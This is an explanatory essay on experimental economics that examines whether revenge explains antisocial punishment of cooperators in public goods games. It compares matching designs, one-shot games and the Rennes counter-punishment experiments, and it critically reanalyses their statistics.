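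Anyone could check this with the raw data, which Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2017) published as *Data from: Antisocial punishment across societies*. If revenge is the main cause, antisocial punishment should be rare in the first round, even in places like Muscat and Athens. The first-round sample is small because each participant makes only three punishment decisions in a round. That gives 3,360 decisions across all sixteen cities but only 132 in Athens, and many of those will be about people who contributed less than the punisher.

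## What does never meeting the same people twice rule out?

If no two players ever meet twice, players can't take revenge on the person who punished them, even by guessing who it was, and they gain nothing by scaring a punisher off. But they can still carry a grudge into the next group and take it out on people who had nothing to do with it. Many experiments with "strangers" only redraw the groups at random, so the same players meet again fairly often.

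### Three ways to form groups

Partner matching keeps the same group together in every round. Stranger matching redraws the groups at random each round, so players may meet again. Perfect-stranger matching follows a schedule in which no two players share a group more than once.

Suppose 24 people play in groups of four, and you have just finished a round with Anna, Ben and Carla. Under random redrawing, your next three group members come from the 23 other people in the room, 20 of whom were not in your group. The probability that all three come from those 20 is

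$$\frac{\binom{20}{3}}{\binom{23}{3}} = \frac{1140}{1771} \approx 0.64$$

So you have about a 36% chance of meeting at least one of Anna, Ben and Carla again in the very next round.

*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) used groups of this size in sessions of 24 and put the probability of a rematch at less than 0.05%. That figure is for meeting the same three people again in one group, which has a probability of 1 in 1,771 (strictly, just over 0.05%), but a player who wants revenge only needs to be grouped again with the person who punished them.

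| 24 players in groups of four | Partner | Stranger | Perfect stranger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of meeting at least one current group member in the next round | 100% | 36% | 0% |
| Chance of meeting one particular punisher in the next round | 100% | 13% | 0% |
| Chance of meeting that punisher at some point in the next six rounds | 100% | 57% | 0% |
| Largest possible number of rounds | no limit | no limit | 7 |

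In a ten-round game where groups are redrawn at random each round, someone who fines you in the first round has a 72% chance of being in your group again.

You probably wouldn't recognise her, though. If all you know about Anna is that she fined you, each person in your next group has a 1/23 chance of being her. You would have to spend about 23 tokens punishing people to do her as much damage as one token aimed at her. In the earlier example with a fixed group and hidden names, it would take about two tokens. Knowing that your punisher probably contributes a lot would improve your odds, but not enough to make revenge on her practical. Randomly redrawing groups therefore protects the actual punisher fairly well, mostly because names are hidden.

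### What perfect strangers cost

A perfect-stranger schedule eventually runs out of people. In groups of four, each round uses up three of the 23 others. With $N$ players in groups of $n$, the number of rounds $R$ can't exceed the whole part of $(N-1)/(n-1)$:

$$R \le \left\lfloor \frac{N-1}{n-1} \right\rfloor = \left\lfloor \frac{23}{3} \right\rfloor = 7$$

Ten rounds in groups of four would need at least 31 people, or 32 to divide evenly into groups. The experimenter also has to get them all into the laboratory at the same time. With fixed groups, four people are enough.

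The formula gives an upper limit that can't always be reached. For 12 players in groups of four, it allows three rounds, but even a second round is impossible. The first round has only three groups, so any four people picked for a group in the second round must include two who have already met. In general, a second round requires at least as many groups as there are people in each group, so at least $n^2$ players.

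### Partners and strangers in Zurich

Fehr and Gächter ran their experiment with 112 students at the University of Zurich in 1996. Forty played in ten fixed groups of four, and 72 played in three sessions of 24, in groups that were redrawn at random. Everyone played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Players learned the total punishment they had received but not who had given it, and the computer shuffled the order of the others' contributions on the screen.

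Each punishment point took away 10% of what the target had earned in that round. The first point cost the punisher one token, and further points cost more, up to 30 tokens for ten points.

With punishment available, partners contributed an average of 17 of their 20 tokens and strangers 11.5. Low contributors received most of the punishment. Fehr and Gächter estimated how many points a player received for each token of difference from the average contribution of the other three:

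| | Strangers | Partners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Points received per token below the others' average | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Points received per token above the others' average | −0.01 | −0.04 |

The estimates for players above the average are not statistically distinguishable from zero, meaning that giving ten tokens more than the others attracted about as much punishment as giving one token more. Generous players still received some punishment, though much less than low contributors did.

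Comparing partners with strangers doesn't isolate revenge either. Partners contributed more, and their contributions were more alike. Among partners, 57% of contributions were within two tokens of the others' average, compared with 26% among strangers. Strangers therefore had more low contributors who might get fined, and more groups in which a low contributor faced someone much more generous. These differences alone could explain a difference in antisocial punishment between the two conditions.

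Fehr and Gächter list five possible reasons for punishing people who contribute more than average, based on a questionnaire after the experiment. Three of these reasons don't involve revenge, so changing the groups shouldn't affect them much. Some players make mistakes, and every mistake counts as punishment because the game has no way to reward anyone. Some very generous players think that even an above-average contribution is too low. Other players want to earn more than the rest of the group.

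The fourth reason is "spiteful revenge", in which free riders punish cooperators because they expect cooperators to punish them. Changing the groups doesn't prevent this, because the retaliation is pre-emptive. The last reason is blind revenge. People can still take it under perfect-stranger matching, but the target is never the person who punished them.

### The perfect-stranger experiment of 2002

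Fehr and Gächter's second experiment, published in 2002, had six rounds of punishment and groups of people who would never meet again. The political theorist Elster (2005) points out that players couldn't build a reputation by punishing in this design. Contributions still rose over the rounds when players could punish.

The price of punishment was also simpler than in the first experiment. Each token the punisher spent took about three tokens from the target, according to Hetzer and Sornette's *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* (2013).

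Hetzer and Sornette combined data from both Fehr and Gächter experiments with data from a third, and plotted how much people spent on punishing targets who gave more or less than they did. They call spending on targets who gave more "anomalous" and leave it out of their simulation of how punishment evolved. Because the plot combines perfect strangers with people who could meet again, it can't show how much antisocial punishment remained once repeat meetings were impossible.

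The Haifa experiment compared fixed groups with perfect strangers and found no significant difference in how much they spent on punishing cooperators.

### Groups of twelve in Prague

Kuběna and colleagues wanted to know whether antisocial punishers single out the most generous person or punish anyone in the more generous half of the group. Groups of four are too small to distinguish the two, so they put 118 people, mostly students at Charles University, into groups of twelve, with two stand-ins filling the empty places. Everyone played six rounds with punishment and six without.

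The paper says that players were "rematched after each round" so that they would ignore each other's past behaviour. But it describes ten groups that each played all the rounds, and reports results separately for each group. This suggests the groups stayed together and only the labels changed.

Some players met more than once, whether the groups were fixed or reshuffled. If the groups were fixed, each player met the same eleven others every round. If the experimenters reshuffled all ten groups, each new group of twelve drew on only ten old groups, so at least two of its members came from the same old group and had already met. Perfect-stranger matching in groups of twelve would need at least 144 people, even for two rounds.

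Low contributors received the most punishment overall. But within the top quarter of contributions, people who gave more received more punishment (rank correlation 0.25). The highest contributors in a round received an average of 0.31 punishment points, compared with 0.16 for others above the median. Their average was 0.47 when the top contribution was far above the rest.

Kuběna and colleagues classified 25 players as malicious for punishing people above the median and punishing higher contributors more than lower ones. Fifteen of them punished a top contributor at least once. The malicious players contributed less than the others, both with and without punishment. In the abstract, Kuběna and colleagues describe everyone who punished the altruistic players as a free rider or low contributor, but the reported tests show only that the malicious players gave less on average.

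Players fined low contributors the most, and those who punished generous players tended to be low contributors themselves, which is roughly the pattern revenge would produce. Kuběna and colleagues say their design can't exclude blind revenge, though they favour as an explanation a kind of envy directed at people who behave very differently from oneself.

They have a good argument against simple rivalry. As in the first Zurich experiment, each punishment point took 10% of the target's earnings. Top contributors earned the least, so hurting them by a given amount cost about 1.54 times as much as hurting low contributors. Someone who only wanted to get ahead of the group should have punished the low contributors instead. But someone who wanted revenge on a suspected punisher might well have paid more, so this argument doesn't help separate revenge from envy.

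### Displaced revenge

Suppose Anna fines Dan in round 1 of a perfect-stranger game. In round 2, Dan contributes 4 tokens and meets Eva, who contributes 20. He knows that Eva can't have fined him, but he is still angry and spends two tokens to punish her. This is displaced revenge, in which someone punished in one group retaliates against different people in a later group. It counts as antisocial punishment, and a researcher who assumed that new groups rule out revenge would attribute it to hostility towards cooperators.

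Dan might see Eva as the same sort of person as Anna. Or he might not care whom he hurts, and then a count of antisocial punishment will miss some of his revenge.

People don't forget a fine when they change groups. In the first Zurich experiment, Fehr and Gächter looked at what players did after being punished for contributing less than the full 20 tokens. Strangers raised their contribution in the next round in 78% of 368 cases, by an average of 3.8 tokens, even though they were in a newly drawn group. Partners did so in 89% of 125 cases, by an average of 4.6 tokens. Some of this would have happened anyway, because people who give unusually little in one round often give more in the next. But strangers raised their contributions nearly as much as partners did, which suggests that people don't need to face the same punishers again to respond to a fine.

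If a fine in one group can make people more generous in the next, it might also make some of them more hostile. The Haifa regression showed no sign of this among people who never met again.

Perfect-stranger data are well suited to testing for displaced revenge. In a fixed group, earlier fines can affect later punishment through revenge on the punisher, displaced revenge and attempts to deter. Never meeting the same people twice rules out revenge on the punisher and deterrence. The remaining effect would still be an imperfect measure of displaced revenge, because a fine could also teach people that punishing is normal in this game. It would also help to compare later rounds with the first punishment round, when people decide whether to punish before anyone has been fined.

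### How behaviour travels through a session

Perfect-stranger matching ensures that no two people meet twice, but the effects of a fine can still reach the person who imposed it through other people. Suppose Anna fines Dan in round 1, Dan takes out his anger by fining Eva in round 2, and Eva takes out hers by fining Anna in round 3. Anna's fine has led to her being fined, even though no pair has met twice.

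Game theorists call this contagion. Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that it can support cooperation even among people who meet at random and can't recognise each other. A player who gets cheated starts cheating everyone, and the cheating spreads. Each person therefore has a reason not to start it, because it would eventually reach them too. A player in a punishment experiment could in principle reason the same way about fines.

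In a session of 24, one person's behaviour can affect everyone within three rounds. Suppose Anna's behaviour in round 1 affects the three others in her group. Under a perfect-stranger schedule, those four people must all be in different groups in round 2, so 16 people could be reacting to Anna directly or indirectly. The other eight are in the two remaining groups. Each group in round 3 can include at most one person from each of those two groups, so it must also include at least two people whom Anna's behaviour may have reached, and they can pass on its influence to the rest.

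Influence spreads slightly more slowly when groups are redrawn at random, because some of Anna's group may be placed together again in round 2. On average, her behaviour then reaches about 13 people by the end of that round instead of 16.

Stricter schedules block these paths. In the simplest one for games in pairs, people sit in two facing rows, and one row moves along by one seat after each round. With 24 people, this allows 12 rounds in which nobody meets anyone their own earlier behaviour could have affected, even indirectly. Ordinary perfect-stranger matching would allow 23 rounds.

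Groups of four make this much harder. After two rounds, only two of the six groups in Anna's session are free of her influence. For a third round she would need three new people from three different such groups, so the schedule has to stop after two. A third round would take at least 28 people, and perhaps many more.

Even a schedule like this doesn't stop displaced revenge. It guarantees that Anna's fine never comes back to her, so she has no strategic reason to worry about it. But Dan still remembers the fine and can take it out on Eva.

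Contagion also reduces the number of independent observations. If everyone in a session can influence everyone else, the whole session counts as one observation. Fehr and Gächter's 40 partners provided ten independent observations, one per group, while their 72 strangers provided only three, one per session. Getting ten independent observations from ten-round perfect-stranger sessions in groups of four would take at least 320 people.

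### Do random and perfect strangers behave differently?

Perfect strangers requires more people per session than random redrawing, so it would be convenient if random redrawing worked just as well. Botelho, Harrison and colleagues (2005), in *Testing Static Game Theory with Dynamic Experiments*, compared the two with 180 students at the University of Central Florida, who played ten rounds of a public goods game in pairs. Four sessions of 24 or 26 people used perfect strangers, and nine sessions of 6 to 16 people used random redrawing.

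Average contributions started at about 5 of 20 tokens with perfect strangers and about 8 with random strangers, and declined in both groups. After adjusting for the students' characteristics and the rules of each session, Botelho and colleagues estimated that perfect strangers were 30 percentage points more likely than random strangers to contribute nothing, though the figure in the paper's introduction is 40. Among people who contributed something, the amount did not differ significantly between the groups. Botelho and colleagues attribute the difference in zero contributions to some people treating random redrawing as a repeated game and trying to build a reputation.

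The evidence for this is weaker than the 30-point difference suggests, because the p-value is 0.055 and the estimate depends on how the model handles session size. The size variable equals the number of participants for random strangers and zero for perfect strangers, so the 30 points compare perfect strangers with a hypothetical random-stranger session of zero people. The estimated chance of contributing also falls by 2.4 points with each extra participant in a random-stranger session, so the difference is roughly 16 points for a session of six and disappears at about twelve. The effect of session size isn't statistically significant either, so these figures are very rough.

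It is also unclear how to apply the result to groups of four. A player in one of the random pair sessions had between a 7% and a 20% chance of meeting the same person in the next round. In Fehr and Gächter's sessions of 24, a player had a 36% chance of meeting at least one group member again and a 13% chance of meeting any particular one. Which of these two numbers matters depends on whether people worry about meeting any group member again or a specific one.

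More studies compare partners with random strangers, and Botelho and colleagues discuss several that James Andreoni and Rachel Croson had reviewed. In Andreoni's 1988 experiment, strangers contributed more than partners, at 20.7 tokens against 16.6, but the difference was no longer significant when Botelho and colleagues reanalysed his data. Croson's 1996 replication found that partners contributed more. Two other studies found little overall difference. In an experiment by Claudia Keser and Frans van Winden with 160 people, partners contributed more than twice as much as strangers, at 4.5 of 10 tokens against 1.9.

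All of these comparisons concern contributions. Botelho and colleagues' students also played a game with punishment, but the paper uses it only to control for the students' earlier experience. People who contribute less when they can't build a reputation might also use punishment less as a deterrent, but contribution data can't show whether they do.

The only comparison of random and perfect strangers that covers punishment is in a footnote to Fehr and Gächter's 2000 paper. Fehr and Gächter also ran sessions in which nobody could meet the same person twice, and they report that neither contributions nor punishment differed significantly from the random-stranger sessions. They give no numbers, citing lack of space.

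Botelho and colleagues object that the punishment rounds always came first in these sessions, and that participants were guaranteed to meet new people only in the first six rounds. This matters less for punishment than for contributions, because the guarantee applied to the punishment rounds. A bigger problem for measuring antisocial punishment is that the footnote covers all punishment together. Most punishment falls on free riders, so antisocial punishment could have changed a lot without noticeably changing the total.

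## How much antisocial punishment is left in a game played once?

In a game played once, players have no earlier fine to avenge and no later round to influence. Some still punish generous people, but the share who do varies a lot between populations. In two neighbouring Russian cities, adults aged 30 and over spent almost as much on punishing a person who had matched or exceeded their contribution as on punishing a free rider. In another one-shot experiment, only two people out of 56 punished anyone antisocially.

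### What a single round removes

When Dan decides whether to punish Anna in a one-shot game, she hasn't cost him anything yet, and she will never get another chance to punish him. This rules out revenge on the punisher, displaced revenge and deterrence. The first punishment round of a repeated game doesn't rule out deterrence, and perfect-stranger matching doesn't rule out displaced revenge.

The drawback is that each person makes very few decisions, with no chance to learn from mistakes.

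### Four groups of Russians

Gächter and Herrmann (2006), in *The Limits of Self-Governance in the Presence of Spite*, analysed the decisions of 566 people in and around the city of Kursk and in a village 400 miles east of Moscow. They compared people who grew up under communism with people who grew up after it, and city dwellers with villagers. The participants classed as older were at least 30 and came from all walks of life. Most of the younger ones were students of about 20.

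People played in groups of three. Each had 20 tokens, and each token put in the pot paid 0.5 tokens to every member of the group. As in the sixteen cities, a player could spend one token to remove three from another player.

The table shows the average amount people spent on punishment for each group member they could have punished. The last row comes from Fehr and Gächter's perfect-stranger experiment in Zurich, which had the same price of punishment.

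| | Spent per free rider | Spent per person who gave the same or more | Second figure as a share of the first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older urban | 1.54 | 1.19 | 78% |
| Older rural | 2.26 | 0.79 | 35% |
| Young urban | 1.51 | 0.59 | 39% |
| Young rural | 1.53 | 1.08 | 70% |
| Zurich students | about 1.5 | 0.34 | 23% |

(The 1.5 for Zurich is 0.34 divided by 0.23.)

These are averages per target, and they understate how much of the total punishment was antisocial. If two people contribute different amounts, the higher contributor can punish a free rider and the lower contributor can punish antisocially. If they contribute the same amount, any punishment between them is antisocial. So there are normally at least as many opportunities for antisocial punishment (663 in the Russian data) as for punishing free riders (469).

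If that split was similar in all four groups, older urban participants spent about 10% more in total on antisocial punishment than on punishing free riders. Young urban participants spent about 55% as much on antisocial punishment as on punishing free riders.

Participants earned less in the game with punishment. Older urban participants earned an average of 13.7 tokens in that game, compared with 24.7 in the game without punishment. On the same assumption, antisocial punishment accounted for slightly over half of the tokens lost to punishment.

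The paper's title no longer included the word "spite" when it was published in a journal as *The limits of self-governance when cooperators get punished* (2011), and the abstract referred simply to punishment of contributors. This seems like an improvement, since spite is only one possible motive.

### Why 78% and 23% don't measure the effect of the design

Comparing the Russian figures with the Zurich one does not show how a one-shot game affects antisocial punishment. The Zurich students played six rounds with punishment, so after the first round some of them had already been fined and might have wanted revenge. The Russians had no earlier fines to avenge, yet they punished antisocially more. If the design were the only difference, removing the last opportunities for revenge would have increased antisocial punishment, which is hard to believe.

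A more natural explanation is that the participants differed. The four Russian groups all played by the same rules, but their ratios ranged from 35% to 78%. The Zurich students also had several rounds to get used to the game.

The ratio can also be misleading. Older villagers have the lowest ratio of the four Russian groups because they punished free riders so heavily, but they spent more per target on antisocial punishment than young urban participants did.

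The gap between 78% and 39% also doesn't show that older Russians are more antisocial than younger ones, because older people have the higher ratio only in the city. In the countryside, the young have the higher ratio, at 70% against 35%. Gächter and Herrmann found no significant effect of age or of living in the countryside on antisocial punishment. But their regression estimates one effect for age and one for residence, so opposite effects of age in the two places could easily go undetected.

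The comparison shows that high levels of antisocial punishment are possible when nobody has an earlier punishment to avenge. It can't show how much revenge would add, because that would require people from the same population to play both versions.

### Grievances from the other game

The Russian game wasn't quite one-shot for everyone. Each group played once with punishment and once without, with the same members both times. Some groups played with punishment first and others played with it second. The groups learned about the second game only after finishing the first.

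Players in groups that started with punishment had no history together and no reason to expect a future together, whereas those in groups that started without it could already have a grievance about low contributions when they reached the punishment stage.

Suppose you give 16 tokens in the first game and another player gives 2. You feel exploited and give only 5 in the second game, while the other player gives 6. You then fine that player for giving so little in the first game. The fine counts as antisocial punishment because the other player gave more than you in the second game, but you aren't acting out of hostility towards cooperators. You also aren't taking revenge for a punishment, since nobody has punished anyone yet.

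People did change their contributions in roughly this way. Those who had given at least the median amount in the game without punishment cut their contributions by an average of 19.3% in the next game, while low contributors mostly did not raise theirs. This brought contributions closer together and made ties and reversals more likely.

Gächter and Herrmann combined the two orders when they calculated the ratios because the patterns of punishment looked very similar. Their regressions allow a rough check of this similarity. The table shows the estimated effect of playing the game with punishment second rather than first. Positive numbers mean more punishment. The estimates are on the statistical model's underlying scale, not in punishment points actually assigned.

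| Punishment measured | Effect of playing it second | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Antisocial punishment, all groups | 1.06 | 0.80 |
| Punishment of free riders, all groups | −0.30 | 0.76 |
| All punishment, older urban | −0.52 | 1.26 |
| All punishment, older rural | 3.74 | 1.83 |
| All punishment, young urban | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| All punishment, young rural | 0.00 | 0.99 |

The estimate for antisocial punishment has the sign expected if grievances carried over, but it isn't statistically significant (p ≈ 0.18). The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 2.6, so these data don't rule out a sizeable effect.

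Only the older villagers show a significant effect (p ≈ 0.04). With four groups tested, at least one would reach the 5% level by chance about 19% of the time, so this is weak evidence too. The result also covers all punishment, not just the antisocial kind.

Recalculating the ratios using only the groups that began with punishment would remove the problem, though it would leave fewer observations.

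### Life outside the laboratory

A game played once is also not truly one-shot if the players meet again at work or in the shop. On average, older villagers knew 43% of the other people in their session, and young rural participants knew 25%. If the groups were random, about half of the older villagers had at least one acquaintance in their group.

To keep participants anonymous, Gächter and Herrmann separated them with cardboard partitions and collected their decisions in closed envelopes. Participants never learned who was in their group, so a villager couldn't use the game to take revenge on a particular neighbour. He might still have worried that people would discuss their decisions afterwards, or have thought of the whole room as people he had a history with.

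Acquaintance among participants doesn't seem to explain the high ratios. The highest, 78%, was among older urban participants, who knew only about 3% of the others, so if anything acquaintance affected that figure least. The lowest was among the older villagers. In the regression for antisocial punishment, people who knew more of the others punished slightly less, though the estimate is far from significant.

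### Which contributors punish antisocially?

If antisocial punishment were mainly free riders punishing cooperators, it should be concentrated among people unwilling to cooperate. This is hard to check from contributions alone, because someone might contribute nothing either out of selfishness or because she expects the others to contribute nothing.

Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, separated the two by first asking participants how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three group members. They called people who gave more when others gave more "dispositional conditional cooperators" and people who gave nothing regardless "dispositional free riders". In their first study, 49% were conditional cooperators and 27% were free riders. They left the rest out of the analysis.

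Participants then played a one-shot public goods game in groups of four, with or without punishment. In the first study, each token spent on punishment took two from the target. In a second study, 272 people were randomly assigned to a rate of either three tokens or one taken for each token spent. They learned their rate only after contributing, so it couldn't affect their contributions.

Weber and colleagues report the following antisocial punishment in their supplementary material:

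| | Conditional cooperators: average spent | Conditional cooperators: share who did it | Free riders: average spent | Free riders: share who did it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Study 1 (one token takes two) | 0.04 | 5% | 0.00 | 0% |
| Study 2 (one token takes three) | 0.23 | 10% | 0.41 | 19% |
| Study 2 (one token takes one) | 0.09 | 8% | 0.18 | 3% |

None of the differences between the two types is significant, but the samples are so small that only a very large difference would have been. The test statistic for the first study implies that the 5% was 2 people out of 38 and the 0% was none out of 18. Even if 15% of free riders were antisocial punishers, a sample of 18 would contain none about one time in 20.

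These studies show that people who are willing to cooperate sometimes punish antisocially in a game with no earlier rounds. This agrees with the evidence from the sixteen cities that the same people often punish both low and high contributors. The studies can't show, however, that the two types are equally antisocial.

The types also punished low contributors about equally. In the second study, conditional cooperators spent an average of 0.87 on punishing them and free riders spent 0.90. Albrecht, Kube and Traxler (2018), in *Cooperation and Norm Enforcement*, classified 628 people by how they cooperated and how they punished, and found that the two were aligned for most of them. But they found a sizeable share of free riders who punished other free riders. Whether someone is a free rider is evidently a poor guide to whom they will punish.

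When each token spent on punishment took only one from the target, punishing couldn't help anyone get ahead of the target. A few people still punished antisocially, as in the one-shot games of Claessens and colleagues. There was less antisocial punishment than when each token took three, but the smaller effect of each token could alone explain the difference.

### Punishing first because you expect a fine

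A single round can't rule out pre-emptive retaliation. Dan gave 4 tokens and Anna gave 20, so he may expect her to fine him and decide to fine her as well, even if he has never played before.

Dan can't defend himself by punishing Anna pre-emptively, because everyone punishes at the same moment and his fine can't stop or reduce hers. It can only make sure that she loses something too. If he cares about that, pre-emptive retaliation could give him the same satisfaction as ordinary revenge.

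Antisocial punishment could also sustain itself. If everyone in a city expects everyone else to punish indiscriminately, each person has a motive for revenge, and acting on it confirms the expectation. There would then be a lot of antisocial punishment in the first and only round, and shuffling players or hiding their names would not reduce it.

Weber and colleagues asked participants how angry they were with each group member, and some of the answers might seem to support this account. In the first study, when punishment was possible, free riders were angrier than conditional cooperators at people who had contributed more than they had. Weber and colleagues suggest the free riders may have been anticipating punishment.

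The details make this less convincing. In the regression, a conditional cooperator's anger fell as the other person's generosity increased, while a free rider's anger stayed about the same rather than rising. The estimated difference between the types was at least as large in the version without punishment, where nobody could expect a fine, although it wasn't significant there. The difference also didn't appear in the second study. The free riders in the first study spent nothing on antisocial punishment, whether they were angry or not.

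These free riders apparently did expect fines. Without punishment, 78% of free riders contributed nothing, while those who faced punishment contributed nearly as much as the conditional cooperators. Expecting punishment led them to contribute more, which may have left them with less to retaliate against.

The Russian data are harder to interpret. If people punish those they expect to punish them, low contributors should do most of the antisocial punishing, and the most generous people should receive most of it. Older urban participants spent almost two tokens punishing each person who gave at least 11 tokens more than they did, compared with a little over one on each person who gave the same amount. But across all four groups, Gächter and Herrmann found no significant relationship between antisocial punishment and either the punisher's own contribution or how much more the target had given.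 Young villagers punished people less the further those people's contributions exceeded their own.

That is evidence against the simplest version, in which free riders punish the people likely to punish them. It is weaker evidence about a population where people expect punishment from anyone. To test that version, an experimenter could ask players whom they expect to punish them, or let only one randomly chosen member of each group punish. That member would have no reason to expect a fine, so any antisocial punishment would need another explanation.

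### Habits from ordinary life

Few encounters in ordinary life are both anonymous and certain never to recur. In the laboratory, people may therefore follow habits that make sense among neighbours and colleagues, such as standing up to anyone who might push them around. If so, they would still punish in a one-shot game, even though the reasons behind the habit no longer apply.

The habit explanation is plausible, and no one-round design can exclude it. But a habit of retaliating needs a provocation, and in a single round nobody has been fined before choosing whom to punish. Such a habit could produce antisocial punishment only if people anticipate a fine, which is the pre-emptive case again, or are still angry about something that happened outside the game. A habit of intimidating strangers fits better because it needs no provocation, and it would be misplaced deterrence rather than revenge.

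People also show some signs of noticing when a game is one-shot. In the study by Weber and colleagues, free riders contributed an average of only 1.85 of 20 tokens when nobody could punish them, so they weren't cooperating out of a habit of protecting their reputation. Other free riders, who played the version with punishment, paid to punish low contributors even though this couldn't earn them anything in a one-shot game. Free riders seem to consider money when deciding how much to contribute, but something else when deciding whether to punish. Their low contributions therefore don't prove that habit has no influence on punishing.

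Gächter and Herrmann found no significant difference in antisocial punishment between rural and urban participants. This is only a loose test of whether the punishment comes from habits formed in repeated dealings. Those habits might be strongest in villages, where people know each other and meet constantly, but city dwellers have neighbours and colleagues too.

The origin of the behaviour may not matter much to the question of revenge. Someone who has learned from a hard life to fine generous strangers will do so in a new group without provocation, and a one-shot game is supposed to detect that disposition. The habit objection is more damaging to the claim that such people have a settled dislike of cooperation, since they might behave quite differently once they were used to one-shot encounters.

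### Players who misunderstand the game

The third objection is that some antisocial punishment is error, which Fehr and Gächter also listed among its possible causes. Mistakes are most likely in a one-shot game because every player is a beginner, so the design that best rules out revenge is also the most prone to confusion.

Gächter and Herrmann tested whether participants could calculate payoffs, and dropped the 40 out of 606 who couldn't answer all the questions correctly. But assistants helped people who were struggling, so some who passed may have understood less than their answers suggest. Participants could also calculate payoffs correctly without seeing that punishing can't raise their own earnings.

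Their second reply is that better-educated people should be less confused, yet didn't punish antisocially any less. People with a university degree punished antisocially slightly more, as did members of voluntary organisations. Both effects are significant only at the 10% level, in a regression with more than a dozen variables, so they could well be chance. The results give no evidence that education reduces antisocial punishment, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule that out.

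Suppose a confused player picks a number of points from zero to ten at random, five on average, and nobody else punishes antisocially. Confusion could then explain the average of 1.19 among older urban participants if about 24% of these decisions were random, and the Zurich average of 0.34 if about 7% were. For people who had passed a test on the rules, 24% seems too high, but 7% doesn't. Confusion is therefore a more serious rival explanation where antisocial punishment is rare.

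Confused players should also punish generous and selfish people alike. The older urban participants didn't, since they spent significantly more on punishing free riders who had given less. Young villagers were closer to this pattern, because the amount they spent on punishing a free rider didn't depend significantly on how much less than them that person had given. But they punished the most generous people less, which random choice wouldn't produce. Some of their 70% could be error and some could be a willingness to hurt anyone, and a single round of decisions isn't enough to tell the two apart.

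A related criticism applies to how Weber and colleagues sort people into types. Someone may contribute more when others do because she wrongly believes this will earn her the most, not because she is a conditional cooperator. Weber and colleagues reply that other methods find the same types, and that a study of more than 2,000 people still found them after accounting for this mistake. That supports the classification, but because it concerns contributions, it doesn't show that the few people who punished antisocially knew what they were doing.

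To reduce confusion, players could first practice several rounds of punishment against a computer, with no money at stake, and then play one real round with strangers. They would know how the game works without having anyone to resent. If antisocial punishment stayed as high as it was among older urban participants in Russia, confusion would be a poor explanation for it.

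## What do experiments that switch revenge on and off show?

Some experiments have changed what players knew or when they could punish. When people can see who punished them and can punish again, many retaliate, and contributions fall. But people also sometimes punish generous players before anyone knows they have been fined. None of these experiments compares antisocial punishment with and without revenge, so we still don't know how much of it revenge explains.

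### Why separate studies aren't enough

Separate studies differ in their participants, rules and number of rounds as well as in whether they allow revenge, so the comparison between Russia and Zurich couldn't isolate the effect of revenge.

Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007), in *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*, faced a similar problem with two earlier experiments. Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, had found that letting people retaliate against their punishers largely cancelled the benefits of punishment. Cinyabuguma and colleagues had found that contributions rose when people could punish others for how they had punished. Because the two experiments differed in timing and payoffs, nobody could tell which effect was stronger.

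A single experiment can draw all participants from the same pool, use the same payoffs and vary only whether Dan learns that Anna fined him. Any difference in behaviour is then probably due to that information, though part of the effect may be indirect. For example, if Anna stops fining Dan because she fears revenge, Dan may contribute less, which changes who can punish whom antisocially.

### Five versions of one game in Rennes

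Denant-Boemont and colleagues had 120 students at the University of Rennes play 20 rounds in fixed groups of four. Six groups played each of the five versions of the game. The computer reshuffled the players' labels after every round. In every version except the Baseline, players could punish again within the same round, after learning something about the first punishment stage.

| Version | What Dan learns before he can punish again | Average contribution (of 20) | Points assigned per player, first stage | Points assigned per player, second stage |
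| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No Revenge | Who punished the others, but not who punished him | 16.2 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Baseline | No second stage | 15.5 | 1.51 | none |
| Full Information | Who punished whom, including him | 10.6 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Revenge Only | Who punished him, but not who punished the others | 7.2 | 0.73 | 0.38 |

The fifth version had five punishment stages with full information.

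The cleanest comparison is between No Revenge and Full Information, which differ only in whether Dan learns who punished him. Contributions were 5.6 tokens lower in Full Information, where he does (p < 0.01). The gap between the Baseline and Revenge Only is larger, at 8.3 tokens, but Revenge Only both adds a second punishment stage and reveals who the punishers were.

Groups varied a lot around these averages. Five of the six No Revenge groups contributed more than 17 tokens on average, and the sixth contributed 7.5. One Revenge Only group averaged 16.

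Players assigned about half as many first-stage punishment points in Revenge Only as in the Baseline. Fear of revenge can't fully explain this difference, because first-stage punishment was slightly lower in No Revenge, where targets couldn't see who had punished them, than in Revenge Only. With two stages, players could save some punishment for later, and splitting it was cheaper because the price per point rose with the number of points assigned in a stage.

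Second-stage punishment was almost the same in No Revenge and Revenge Only, but people seem to have had different reasons for it. Denant-Boemont and colleagues estimated how it depended on what the target had just done:

| Effect on second-stage punishment | Revenge Only | Full Information | No Revenge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each point the target had just assigned to the punisher | 1.15 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
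| Each token the target gave below the others' average | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

(These estimates are on the statistical model's underlying scale, not in points actually assigned.)

In the Revenge Only condition, people punished those who had just punished them, regardless of how far below average the target had contributed. In the No Revenge condition, people still punished low contributors in the second stage.

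The 0.66 for No Revenge is surprising because players couldn't see who had punished them. Denant-Boemont and colleagues interpret it as blind revenge, with players guessing that whoever punished others heavily had probably punished them too. But in the same regression, people who punished others more than average received less second-stage punishment in No Revenge, which doesn't fit that explanation. Players might have used contributions to guess who had punished them. Or people who had lost a lot might have punished everyone, which could also make the estimate positive because the regression doesn't control for the total punishment a player had received.

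The regression estimates may also be less precise than reported. The paper lists 2,880 observations for each version, but 24 players making three decisions in each of 20 rounds produce only 1,440. If every decision was counted twice, the standard errors should be about 1.4 times as large as reported, but the nonzero estimates in the table would still be significant.

Denant-Boemont and colleagues don't report how much punishment in each version was antisocial. But some second-stage punishment in Revenge Only hit players who had contributed more than the others' average. For each point these players received, they cut their next contribution by about 0.77 tokens. Retaliation also seems to have discouraged punishing. Players in Revenge Only who had punished more than average assigned about half a point less in the next round for each second-stage point they received.

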